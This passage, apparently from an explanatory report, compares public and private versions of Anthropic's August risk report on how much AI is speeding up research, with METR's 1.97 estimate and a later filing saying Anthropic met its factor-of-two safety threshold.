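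The company's August risk report shows why access matters. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. The difference is small, but Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for a dramatic acceleration at a factor of two, provided that AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.
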